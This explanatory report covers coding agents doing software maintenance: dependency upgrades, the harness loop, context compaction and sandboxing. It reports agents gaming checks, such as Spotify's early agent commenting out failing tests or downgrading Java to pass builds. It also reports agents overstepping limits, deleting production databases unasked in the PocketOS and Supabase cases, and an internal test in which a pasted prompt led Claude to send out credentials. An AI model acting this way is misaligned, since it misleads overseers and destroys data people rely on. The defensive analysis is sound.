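# Coding Agents for Software Maintenance: Terminal Access, Sandboxes and Reliability

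## What work is being delegated, and to what kind of program?

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads a program's source code, runs commands and edits files until a task seems done. Companies now give these agents a good deal of software maintenance, which means keeping existing code running, secure and up to date while everything around it changes. The most common maintenance task is the dependency upgrade, in which a project moves to a newer version of an outside package it uses. Another is the linter migration, in which a team adopts new rules for its code and has to fix every old line that breaks them.

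A language model by itself only produces text. A second program, the harness, gives it tools, runs the commands it writes and feeds back the output. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot CLI are harnesses. A developer might type "upgrade this package to version 10 and get the tests passing", and the agent then opens files, makes edits, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again.

### One upgrade from start to finish

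*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a real case to show what an upgrade involves, and the same case illustrates most of the vocabulary. The project is js-wacz, a JavaScript tool for packaging web archives. Its repository, the folder of source files together with the history of every change to them, is on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The tool has to list files whose names match a pattern, and its developers use a package called glob for that, which makes glob a dependency of js-wacz.

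A file called the manifest lists a project's dependencies and their versions. In JavaScript projects the manifest is `package.json`, and in js-wacz it listed glob at version 8.1.0. Glob has its own dependencies, which can have others in turn (these are called transitive dependencies), so a second file, the lockfile, records the exact version of every package in the dependency tree.

Version numbers usually follow a convention called semantic versioning. A change in the last number, say from 8.1.0 to 8.1.1, means something was fixed. A change in the middle number means something was added without breaking existing code. A change in the first number means code written for the old version may stop working.

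Dependabot, a bot that GitHub runs, opened a pull request (a set of changes that people can inspect before the project accepts it) to move js-wacz from glob 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. The bot edited only the manifest and the lockfile, but the code also had to change because version 10 of glob offered its file-listing function under a different name. Where js-wacz had called `glob.sync(path)`, it now had to import and call `globSync(path)`. A change in a dependency that makes existing code fail or behave differently is called a breaking change. A human contributor added a second commit (a saved batch of edits) that fixed the call in the source file and in a test file, and the maintainers merged the pull request.

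Automated tools can catch many mistakes in this kind of work. Type checkers and linters both inspect code without running it. A type checker reports values of the wrong type, such as text passed to a function that expects a number. A linter reports breaches of style or correctness rules; ESLint, the usual linter for JavaScript, can flag a variable that is never used. A test suite runs the code and compares the results with expected ones. One test in js-wacz, for instance, depends on a count of the sample files in a folder. Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds the project and runs such checks on every pull request, then shows reviewers a green tick or a red cross beside the proposed change.

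### Why the work piles up

The js-wacz repair took a few lines, but many such repairs are needed and nothing forces anyone to do them today. *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild* (2023) examined 18,415 packages built with Maven, a standard build tool for Java, and found that 71.6% of their 142,355 direct dependencies were out of date. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) observes that many developers follow the maxim that one should not fix what is not broken. This makes some sense, since each upgrade risks a breakage now for a benefit that may never be visible, but old versions accumulate known security holes.

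This affects large companies most. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the music-streaming company's production codebase grew seven times faster than its number of engineers, and that migrations became developers' main source of frustration. According to the first part of the series *Fleet Management at Spotify*, one Java runtime upgrade took eight months and about 2,000 semi-automated pull requests. A new release of the company's own service framework used to take around 200 days to reach 70% of its backend services.

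Library maintainers cannot prevent breaking changes just by being careful. Spotify's engineers cite Hyrum's law, which holds that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behavior, whatever the documentation promises. A bug fix for one user is then a breaking change for another. This is one reason not to rely too much on version numbers. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 97 studies and concluded that maintainers systematically violate semantic versioning, regularly including breaking changes in releases whose version numbers indicate none.

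### Bots and codemods

Automation of this work predates language models. Greenkeeper, an early dependency bot, watched for new releases and opened pull requests to adopt them. A 2017 study, described by He et al., found that projects with Greenkeeper updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often but merged only 32% of its pull requests. After an update broke their code, developers became suspicious of later ones, and they received so many notifications that they began to ignore them.

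Its successors, Renovate and Dependabot, both date from 2017. Renovate's *Use Cases* describes how the bot scans a repository for manifests, checks for newer versions of the dependencies they list, and updates the manifest, for example from 1.0.0 to 1.1.0. It then runs the package manager, the program that installs dependencies, to regenerate the lockfile, commits both files and opens a pull request. Dependabot works in much the same way, but by default it ignores a new release for the first three days. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates* explains that this delay gives the release time to stabilize. The developer is supposed to check that the tests pass, read the release notes and merge.

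A study of 1,823 GitHub projects by He and colleagues found that projects fell less far behind on updates after adopting Dependabot. The median project had received 204 Dependabot pull requests, which left maintainers with many release notes to read. GitHub had tried to ease suspicion of the updates with a "compatibility score", the share of CI runs that passed when other projects made the same version change, but most updates had too little data for the score to be useful.

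Bots change version numbers, while programmers write codemods to change code. A codemod is a script that makes the same mechanical edit across many files. The simplest are little more than find-and-replace. Better ones parse each file into a syntax tree, a representation of its grammatical structure, so they can rename a function without renaming the same word in a comment.

Spotify built a system called Fleetshift around the idea. An engineer packages a codemod in a container, a self-contained bundle of a program and everything it needs to run. Fleetshift runs the container against each target repository and opens a pull request with the changes. Spotify reports in the third part of the series that Fleetshift created more than 270,000 pull requests in 2022. The system merged 77% of them automatically once the tests passed, and people merged another 11%. The framework release that had taken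 200 days to reach most services now took less than seven.

So rule-based automation was already a success, at least for simple changes, before anybody put a language model into it.

### Where the rules run out

A dependency bot cannot adapt code to a new version of a package. Dependabot could raise glob to 10.3.3 but could not rename the call. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) lists breaking API changes (changes to the functions a package offers to other programs), deprecated calls and incompatible types as cases that need edits across a project. GitHub offers coding agents for these cases.

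A codemod could rename the call, and on js-wacz a one-line find-and-replace would have been enough. But among a thousand repositories, some will have imported glob under another name, and others will have wrapped the call in a helper function or passed the function as a value without calling it immediately. The script's author must foresee each variant and write a rule for it. An unforeseen variant results in a missed or wrong edit.

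Spotify's script for updating Maven dependencies mainly finds `pom.xml` files and changes version numbers in them, yet handling all the corner cases pushed it past 20,000 lines, according to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later*. Only a few teams had the expertise to write anything more ambitious. Spotify's scripts cut migration times from nearly a year to under a week for 70% of its components, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), which reports on a talk by two Spotify engineers. Edge cases held up the other 30%, leaving migrations half finished and the codebase more varied than before, which makes the next script harder to write.

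Most dependency updates need no work beyond what rules can handle. *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild* reports that when those outdated Maven dependencies were updated, 11.58% of the updates contained breaking changes that affected the project using them. In *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?*, Fan, Yin and Chen (2026) labeled 497 dependency-update pull requests by hand and found that 72 of them (14.5%) had needed a substantive repair, such as a source edit, a changed test or a rolled-back package. They had searched for pull requests containing words like "fix" and "rollback", so the share among ordinary updates is probably lower.

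An agent that gets only the upgrades a bot couldn't complete faces a much harder mix than dependency upgrades in general, so any success rate depends on which upgrades were included. The best configuration (one model paired with one harness) that Luo and colleagues tested completed about half of their tasks, all of which needed source repairs. That figure is weak evidence about the easy majority of upgrades, which don't need an agent.

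### Passing the checks and being correct

In theory, the remaining work suits a language model well. It is repetitive, and instructions for it are often available in release notes or a migration guide. A model can also read an unfamiliar helper function and work out what it does, whereas a script needs a rule in advance. Most importantly, a machine can check much of the result. If the project builds and its tests pass, the upgrade seems finished, and an agent can run those checks itself and keep working until they succeed.

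A change is correct if the software then does what its users need. Passing the available checks shows only that a particular set of programs found nothing wrong. "Oracle" is software engineers' term for whatever determines whether a result is correct, and a test suite is at best a partial oracle. A silent failure is a change that passes every check it was given but is still wrong.

Dependency upgrades are unusually prone to silent failure because libraries often change what their code does without changing its interface. Chen and colleagues call these behavioral breaking changes, and call changes to the interface itself syntactic. The renamed function in glob was a syntactic change, so old code stops with an error and somebody notices. As a behavioral example they cite scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, which changed the default value of one setting in a classifier. Programs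 that relied on the default still ran without errors, but in one example the accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.82. Such a change could also lower accuracy, and no compiler or linter would report it in either case. In one sample of 1,519 breaking changes in npm, the main JavaScript package registry, 68.1% were behavioral.

*Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?* (Hejderup and Gousios, 2021) measured how often a project's tests catch faults in its dependencies. In 521 Java projects, chosen for being well tested, the test suites exercised only 58% of the calls to direct dependencies and 20% of the calls to transitive ones. Hejderup and Gousios then planted simple faults in library functions, for example by swapping one comparison operator for another, and ran the projects' tests. On average, the tests detected 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in transitive ones,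 even though the faults were all in functions that the tests execute. A test can run a line of code without checking anything that depends on it. Real upgrades may cause breakages that are easier or harder to detect than planted faults, but 47% would have to be a large underestimate for tests to be a reliable check on upgrades.

A pull request can pass CI even when none of its checks help establish that the update is compatible. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (2024) examined CI checks on Dependabot pull requests and judged 11% of the check runs useless for establishing compatibility. About 1% of the pull requests had only useless checks, and 94% of those passed, compared with 88% of the pull requests that had at least one real build check.

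Singer reports in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that in 2026 an automated dependency upgrade at Spotify passed the company's checks but failed in production and affected listeners. He does not say whether a script or an agent wrote the change, but this hardly matters here because changes from both went through the same kind of checks.

Unlike older bots that edit only version numbers, however, an agent can tamper with the tests. InfoQ reports that early versions of Spotify's own agent got builds to pass by commenting out failing tests or downgrading Java. Forbidding agents to edit test files would also block some correct repairs. In the js-wacz upgrade, the test file called `glob.sync` too, so the human who made the correct repair had to edit the test as well.

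## How does an agent carry out a chore through a terminal?

A terminal is a text window in which a developer types commands and reads their output. Coding agents work the same way, and each command's output becomes part of what the model reads before it writes the next command. An upgrade like the one in js-wacz takes perhaps a dozen of these steps, and a large migration can take hundreds.

### What the model receives

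Before the model produces anything, the harness assembles a long piece of text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex does this. General instructions and definitions of the available tools come near the top, followed by a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the developer, and the current folder and type of shell (the program that interprets typed commands). The user's request, such as "Upgrade glob to 10.3.3 and get the tests passing", comes at the end of the text, which can run to several hundred lines.

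Teams usually keep their standing instructions in a file inside the repository. Claude Code looks for `CLAUDE.md`, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes as a place for project-specific instructions and conventions. Many other agents look for `AGENTS.md`. In js-wacz, such a file might list `npm test` for running the tests and `npm run lint` for running the linter, and require both to pass before the work counts as finished. An agent could find the two commands in the manifest, but it wouldn't find the rule about finishing anywhere in the code. Claude Code can read `AGENTS.md` in place of its own file, but not in every session. Where it can't, the agent may never receive the team's rules, so Anthropic advises teams to import `AGENTS.md` from a `CLAUDE.md`.

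A tool definition consists of a name, a short description and a list of parameters. The shell tool in Codex takes a command, a working folder and a time limit, and only the command is compulsory. To use the tool, the model writes a structured request, roughly like this:

```json
{"name": "shell",
 "arguments": {"command": "cat package.json", "workdir": "/home/dev/js-wacz"}}
```

This is a tool call, which is still only text produced by the model. The harness recognizes the format, runs `cat package.json` (which prints the manifest) and adds the output to the context, the text the model will receive next time.

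### The loop

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, give pseudocode for the loop in Codex and report that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents share its design. In simplified form, with the optional limits added:

```
context = instructions + tool definitions + project notes + request

repeat:
    if context is nearly full:
        context = summary of context
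    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply contains no tool calls:
        show reply to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        run it, if permitted
        add its output (or the refusal) to context
until the turn limit or spending limit is reached
```

The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so Codex sends the whole history again each time. Bolin acknowledges that the total amount of text sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. The provider can reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged part of the history, which keeps the computation needed to run the model closer to proportional to the conversation's length.

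The loop ends when the model writes a reply without a tool call, and no step in it checks the repository against the request. Anthropic's developer kit, which is built on the Claude Code loop, labels a run that ends this way `success`, according to the company's *How the agent loop works*. Runs that hit a limit on turns or spending get error labels instead, but both limits are off by default. The `success` label therefore means that the model stopped calling tools, which is weak evidence that it finished a chore such as updating a package.

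In Claude Code, developers can add their own checks with "Stop hooks", scripts that run when the agent finishes and can validate the result. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses and list "verify-on-stop guards" among the patterns they found. A hook that runs the test suite would catch an agent that stopped with failing tests, but it would miss any bug those tests don't cover.

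### The glob upgrade, step by step

A human made the real repair in js-wacz. An agent given the same task would probably start by printing the manifest, which lists glob at 8.1.0 and the command for running the tests. It would then run `npm install glob@10.3.3`. This rewrites the manifest and the lockfile and reports no problem, because npm does not check whether the project's own code works with the new version. The command satisfies the literal instruction to "upgrade glob", but an agent that stops here has done only as much as Dependabot did.

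Running the tests shows the breakage. The old code begins with `import glob from 'glob'`, which imports the package's default export, the item a file gets when it doesn't request one by name. Glob 10 has only named exports, so Node.js, the program that runs the JavaScript, cannot load the file. SturmA (2025), in *Glob missing in NPM Source Code Build*, reported the same mismatch in another project, with the error "The requested module 'glob' does not provide an export named 'default'". The vendor told users to make sure they had glob 7.1.6. An agent could likewise remove its error by reinstalling the old version. The tests would pass and the agent could stop, but it would have undone the upgrade.

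The agent would do better to look at the new package, which npm has just placed in `node_modules/glob`. Agents usually do this. Luo and colleagues studied 203 upgrade tasks and found that agents using GPT-5.5 inspected the dependency's code or interface in 151 to 178 of them, depending on the harness, but consulted documentation or release notes in only 18 to 97. The installed code is certain to match the version in use, whereas the model may have learned glob from examples written for older versions. Listing the package's exported names will show the agent `globSync`.

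The agent edits `index.js`, changing the import to `import { globSync } from 'glob'` and the call to match. (Importing `{ glob }` and leaving the call as `glob.sync` would also have worked, because Glob 10 keeps that alias.) If the agent changes the import to `globSync` but forgets the call, the next error is misleading. In the source that the Harvard Library Innovation Lab released after the upgrade, the call is inside a block that catches any error and replaces it with a message that the input must be a valid path. The real cause, an undefined name, appears only in the log, so an agent that believed the message would look for a missing file.

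Fixing `index.js` makes js-wacz work again from the command line, but the test suite is still broken because `index.test.js` contains the same old import. An agent that checked the fix by running js-wacz by hand might well stop there and miss this. The first test run did not reveal the second error because Node.js processes an imported file before the file that imports it and halts at the first bad import, which was in `index.js`.

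Rerunning the tests would expose the second error, but a search is a better habit, because tests reveal only the uses they happen to reach:

```
grep -rn "glob" --include="*.js" --exclude-dir=node_modules .
```

This lists every line of the project's JavaScript that mentions glob. Barbaste and colleagues found that all eleven harnesses rely on literal search and on tools that parse code, and that none retrieves code by similarity of meaning. These methods are enough for js-wacz, where only two files needed changing. In a larger project, one file might pass the function to another under a new name, and a search for "glob" would find the first file and miss the second. Luo and colleagues found that incomplete migration was the most common kind of failure, and their checklist for agents includes another search for old usages after the final edit.

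With both files fixed, the tests pass. Nearly any agent would stop here, as the human contributor did, but the upgrade also changed how glob orders its results. Glob 8 sorted them by default, while versions from 9 onward never do. Js-wacz writes files into its archive in the order glob returns them, so their order can now vary between machines. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab's tests still pass because they count the files without checking their order. The change is probably harmless, since software that opens a zip archive finds files by name. However, a program that relied on the order would fail silently, and an agent would probably find out about the change only by reading the release notes.

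### What a shell adds, and what it risks

SWE-agent, an early research system from 2024, gave the model special commands for viewing and editing files rather than relying on a general shell, on the theory that a model needs an interface designed for it. Its simpler successor, mini-SWE-agent, has a shell as its only tool and a core of about 100 lines of code. Barbaste and colleagues note that its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The scores come from different models and dates, so they don't show which design is better, but they suggest that a capable model needs very little besides a shell.

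For the glob upgrade, tools for reading, searching and editing files would have been enough to make the two edits, but not to install the package or run the tests. A harness could provide a special tool for each of those tasks, but it would need others for Java, Go and Python projects, and for teams' own build scripts. A shell covers all of these and also lets the model combine commands. For example, `npm test 2>&1 | tail -n 40` runs the tests and keeps only the last 40 lines of output.

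Claude Code nevertheless has 43 tools. One advantage of specialized tools is that their possible effects are known in advance. Claude Code can run several file reads at once because reading changes nothing, but it runs shell commands one after another in case they interfere with each other. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a harness whose tools can detect that a file has changed since the model last read it. But each additional tool gives the model more to choose from, and *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) describes a trade-off between what the tools can express and how much they confuse the model. Such choices may partly explain why, in the tests by Luo and colleagues, a single model's success rate differed by up to 15 percentage points between harnesses.

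The risk of a shell comes from the same generality. Claude Code can run any command that its user could. Deleting `node_modules` and reinstalling is a routine cure for a broken installation, but the same delete command in the wrong folder destroys source code. Bui argues that no single safeguard is enough for an agent that can run arbitrary commands, and OpenDev has five layers of them:

- instructions in the prompt about safe behavior
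- restrictions on which tools each agent receives
- a system for approving commands
- checks inside the tools, including time limits and a list of dangerous command patterns
- user-written scripts that can block a call

A list of dangerous patterns will always miss some harmful commands, because a shell offers many ways to write the same deletion. This is one reason to run the agent in a sandbox, which limits what a command can reach however the model writes it.

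Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a developer can undo a mistaken edit, but it cannot reverse a command that has altered a database or deployed a program to users.

### When the context fills up

Everything the agent reads stays in the context, which is limited to what the model can take in at once. This limit, the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the tests in *SWE-Milestone* (2026), Claude Code had a window of 200,000 tokens and began summarizing when it was about 80% full. Codex had 272,000 and began at about 90%. Some newer models have much larger windows (Claude Fable 5 takes a million tokens), but Tirmazi and colleagues describe "context rot", a decline in a model's reasoning as its input grows, which makes the usable window smaller than the official one.

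Maintenance work is especially likely to fill this space. A lockfile can run to thousands of lines, and a broken import can make a hundred tests fail, each with its own page of error messages. Harnesses such as OpenDev truncate long outputs, which usually helps but can remove the line that matters. Compilers often print the original error first and the errors it caused afterward, so an agent that keeps only the last 40 lines may miss the original error.

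When the window is nearly full, the harness asks a model to summarize the session and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. An agent without it cannot do long jobs. For example, mini-SWE-agent has no compaction and, according to *Inside the Scaffold*, crashes when the window overflows. But compaction loses detail, and the losses accumulate because each new summary builds on the previous one. The harness usually keeps the full transcript on disk, but the model no longer receives it. Making a fresh summary from the transcript each time would be too slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Claude Fable 5, reducing an 800,000-token history to 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, and the harness would have to repeat this for every query.

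They also tested how much a summary preserves by putting 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service and telling it that the summary would be used only to check whether a given item had been on the list. After compaction, the error rate was close to that of random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, made far fewer errors in the same amount of space. A control experiment showed that the errors came from information lost in compaction.

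This was a harsh test because a list of 15,000 items has no gist to summarize, whereas a coding session is full of repetition and an agent can always reopen a file. Still, big migrations do produce similar lists, such as the files out of 400 that the agent has already converted, or the tests that were failing before it started. An agent that relies on a summary for these may skip files or mistake old failures for ones it caused. Writing the list to a file or rerunning the search is safer.

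The summary may also leave out instructions, such as "don't change the tests" in a developer's first message. Anthropic therefore recommends putting lasting rules in `CLAUDE.md`, which Claude Code sends again with every request. Bui reports a related problem, "instruction fade-out", in which instructions lose their influence over a long session. OpenDev counters it by inserting short reminders when they apply.

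An agent can also save space by using subagents. A subagent is a separate run of the loop that the main agent starts through a tool call and that has its own context. In the glob upgrade, a subagent could read the release notes for every version between 8.1.0 and 10.3.3, most of which have nothing to do with js-wacz, and return a few lines about the changes that matter. Only those lines are added to the main agent's context. On a larger job, a separate subagent could convert each folder. The harness can also restrict a subagent's tools, for instance by letting it read files but not edit them.

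But the main agent sees only the subagent's final answer. If that answer mentions the renamed function and omits the change in sorting, the main agent can't tell that anything is missing. An ordinary subagent also starts without the earlier conversation, so it won't receive a rule the developer gave only there unless the main agent passes it on. Claude Code does load `CLAUDE.md` for subagents, and it can instead start one with a copy of the conversation so far, though this takes up more of the subagent's context. When several subagents have each reported a folder finished, the main agent can still search the whole repository for old calls and run the full test suite itself, which takes two commands.

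## What does a sandbox confine, and what has gone wrong outside one?

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, network addresses and credentials a program can reach. An agent upgrading glob in js-wacz needs to read and write the project folder, run Node.js and download packages. Without a sandbox, its commands can also reach things it doesn't need, such as the developer's tax returns and the password to a customer database.

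A sandbox restricts what a command can do while it runs, so it can stop damage that you couldn't predict from reading the command. Suppose an agent runs `npm test`, and a bug makes one of the test scripts try to delete the wrong folder. In a sandbox, the operating system would refuse the deletion if the folder was outside the permitted area.

### Why files and network both need limits

Filesystem isolation controls which folders a command can read and change. In Anthropic's Claude Code sandbox, commands can write to the agent's working folder and a temporary folder, and can read nearly everything else on the computer.

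Network isolation controls which other computers a command can contact. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox have no direct network connection and must go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested hostname against a list of permitted ones. This allowlist starts out empty.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both filesystem and network isolation to be effective. Without network isolation, a command could read an SSH key (a file that lets its holder log in to a server) and send it to a stranger. Without filesystem isolation, a command could alter software that runs outside the sandbox and has full internet access.

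Those concerns are about attacks, mainly prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. Accidents call for both limits too, because an agent can delete a developer's home folder without using the network, or a cloud database without changing any local files.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like ordinary setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Filters that look for suspicious instructions had little to detect, because the request came from the user, whom the agent is supposed to obey. Blocking access to either the credentials file or the outside address would have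 stopped the theft.

### Choosing a boundary

Developers can set these limits in several ways and often combine them. The setup ratings in this table come from Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*.

| Boundary | What it protects | Cost | What it breaks or leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt (macOS) or bubblewrap (Linux) | Files outside the project, against shell commands | Minimal setup on macOS, low on Linux | Docker stops working, and native Windows has no equivalent in Claude Code |
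| Network proxy with an allowlist | Secrets on the machine and services elsewhere | Somebody has to maintain the list | Most database drivers and plain SSH cannot connect, and the proxy normally checks hostnames without examining encrypted contents |
| Container | Everything on the computer that the developer doesn't share with it | Medium setup | It shares the computer's kernel, and its network is usually open unless the developer restricts it |
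| Remote virtual machine | The developer's whole computer | High setup, or a subscription to a hosted one | Databases and tools on the developer's own machine are normally out of reach |

Seatbelt is part of macOS, and bubblewrap is a small Linux program. Both confine a running program and everything it starts without needing a second copy of the operating system, so they slow commands down very little. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and if a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands unconfined unless the developer has configured it to refuse. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so Claude Code's own file-editing tools and any hooks run outside it. For these reasons Anthropic doesn't consider it sufficient for unattended work, and recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate "sandbox runtime" that applies the same restrictions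 to the entire program.

The breakages matter for upgrades because the agent has to run the tests. Many test suites need a database, which developers often run in a Docker container on their own machine. On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can't connect directly to that database, and it can't start a new one because Docker doesn't work there. Jest, a popular program for running JavaScript tests, can also hang until the developer turns off one of its helpers. Anthropic lets developers exclude particular commands from the sandbox, but an excluded command runs with the developer's full access, so excluding the test command removes the protection from the step that runs the new package's code.

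A container avoids much of this because the tests and the database can both run inside it. It has its own files, plus only the folders that the developer shares with it. Anthropic publishes an example container with a firewall that blocks every address not on an approved list. But containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could expose the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a remote virtual machine runs on somebody else's computer.

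Stronger isolation can make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic first ran Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, entirely inside a virtual machine, so any failure during startup made the product unusable. The company then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' monitoring software also couldn't detect activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets their security teams collect event logs afterward, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

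For everyday users, the most noticeable effect of a sandbox is fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stay inside the boundary no longer need approval. The figure comes from use inside the company, according to *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of Anthropic's announcement. Fewer prompts are useful because people pay less attention to prompts that come too often, but a sandbox could cut prompts this much without preventing any accidents.

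A sandbox also does not ensure that a change is correct. An agent needs write access to the project folder to upgrade a package, so the sandbox will not stop it from commenting out a failing test or quietly reinstalling the old version of glob.

### Upgrades need a stranger's code

An agent can often rename a variable or fix a linter warning without network access, but to upgrade a package it has to download the new version. For glob, the allowlist has to include `registry.npmjs.org`, from which npm downloads packages. Npm keeps a cache in the developer's home folder, so the developer may have to make that folder writable too.

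Installing a package can also run code that nobody on the team has read. A package can include a script that the package manager runs during installation, usually for an innocent reason such as compiling a component for the user's type of processor. Some Python packages also run their own build code. Npm has an option to skip installation scripts, but using it breaks packages that need them. The option also gives limited protection, because the agent's next step is to run the tests, which execute code from the new package and every transitive dependency that comes with it.

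Anyone who gains control of a popular package can therefore run code on the machines of people who install its next release. This is called a supply-chain attack. On March 24, 2026, one hit LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs a common way to call many companies' language models. Willison (2026) discussed the attack that day in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Also that day, Anthropic introduced a mode in which a second model reviews Claude Code's actions before they run. The mode's default rules allowed the agent to install any package that the project's manifest already declared.

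Willison pointed out that this would not protect a project with unpinned dependencies. If a manifest asks for "version 1.0 or later" of a package, an ordinary installation may fetch the newest release, even a malicious one published that morning. He trusts a sandbox more than an AI reviewer because a sandbox applies the same limits every time.

An upgrade is still harder to protect. The rule about declared packages doesn't cover an agent that chooses a package itself or has edited the manifest, so the reviewing model would have to assess `npm install glob@10.3.3` from the command and the conversation, which don't show what the new release contains. A lockfile protects routine installations by fixing every version, but an upgrade replaces those versions. Dependabot's three-day wait before proposing a new release is more useful because it gives other people time to find problems, although it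 also leaves a project vulnerable for longer when the release fixes a security hole.

According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a sandbox limits the damage from dangers such as malicious packages and compromised build scripts. If an agent worked on js-wacz in a sandbox that allowed network access only to the package registry and hid the developer's keys, a malicious version of glob could still wreck the project folder, but it would have little to steal and no direct route to its author's server. However, the malicious version would still be in the lockfile. If it did nothing visible and the tests passed, the team might merge the upgrade, and the code would then run outside the agent's sandbox, on developers' machines and in production.

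A good allowlist limits how long an agent can reach a host, as well as which hosts it can reach. When Claude Code's sandbox and automatic review are both on, the agent can attach a list of hosts to a single command. If the reviewing model approves, only that command can reach those hosts, and only while it runs. The agent could install glob from the registry and then run the tests without network access, if the tests don't need it.

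Anthropic learned from a security report about Cowork that an allowlist can permit more than its author intended. Files left a user's workspace through Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to reach but which also accepts uploads. The proxy now accepts only requests that belong to the user's session. Anthropic suggests thinking of each entry as a "capability grant" that permits everything the service at that address can do. This is a reason to avoid broad entries such as `github.com`, which hosts far more than the one repository an agent needs. A company can go further and run its own read-only copy of the package registry, containing only packages it has approved.

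### Keeping credentials out of reach

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the access its task requires. Upgrading glob requires no password, because the package is public. Upgrading a private package requires a token (a string of characters that works like a password) that can download packages but not publish them. Opening a pull request requires permission to push a branch, but not to merge it.

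Developers' machines usually accumulate access tokens in configuration files, environment variables (named values that programs inherit when they start) and forgotten scripts. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read credential files unless the developer blocks them, and it has no built-in list of files to block. Developers can withhold a specific file or variable, or "mask" it, which gives the command a placeholder. When the command sends a request to an approved host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value, so the request works without the command ever having the secret. On a Mac, masking a file blocks it instead.

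In Anthropic's hosted sessions, the user's GitHub token stays outside the virtual machine, so nobody can steal it from the sandbox. The session presents its own limited credential to a proxy that handles all traffic with GitHub. The proxy can check, for example, that the agent is pushing only to its assigned branch, and then attaches the real token.

An agent can still misuse a credential it cannot see. If a token permits its holder to delete databases and the proxy forwards every request, the agent can delete a database without reading the token. Besides hiding credentials to prevent theft, operators can restrict what those credentials permit to prevent such accidents.

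### The PocketOS database

Some of the worst reported damage involved no attacker. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, an agent (Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor harness) was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes before customers see them. The company's founder, Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

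The agent encountered a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at the cloud provider Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's tokens allowed every operation, including deleting storage. A single request, which took nine seconds, deleted the live production database that customers depended on, along with its backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume.

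Crane wrote his account about 30 hours later, when the newest backup he could restore was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were, and he spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the missing data. Abdelwahab reports on Railway's blog that the customer has all of it back, and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, puts the recovery two days after the deletion. The lasting harm was an outage and a great deal of emergency work.

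Crane highlights a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. A model asked to explain an earlier action will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, so the confession is weak evidence about why the agent deleted the volume. It does suggest that the rules were in the agent's instructions and didn't stop it. Crane concludes that the service receiving a destructive request has to enforce the limits, which seems right.

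A token restricted to managing web domains would have prevented the loss, but according to Crane, Railway didn't offer one. PocketOS could have stored the token where the agent couldn't read it. Blocking the usual credential files might not have been enough, since this token was in a file unrelated to the task. An allowlist without Railway's address would also have stopped the request, but it would have been practical only if the agent could do its staging work without contacting Railway.

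### A production database in place of a disposable one

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian news site SecurityLab, retells the July 2026 case from the developer's Reddit post. The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's production database, hosted on Supabase. The developer had also allowed the model to run commands and repair problems with the database's structure and content.

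The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through a series of scripts called migrations. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of the structure. For this comparison, Prisma can empty a disposable "shadow" database and rebuild it from the scripts. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the production database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of scripts.

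All 22 tables were reset, and the site lost its user accounts, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old scripts didn't mention them. The developer recovered much of the information from backups and other copies, but the site still needed rebuilding.

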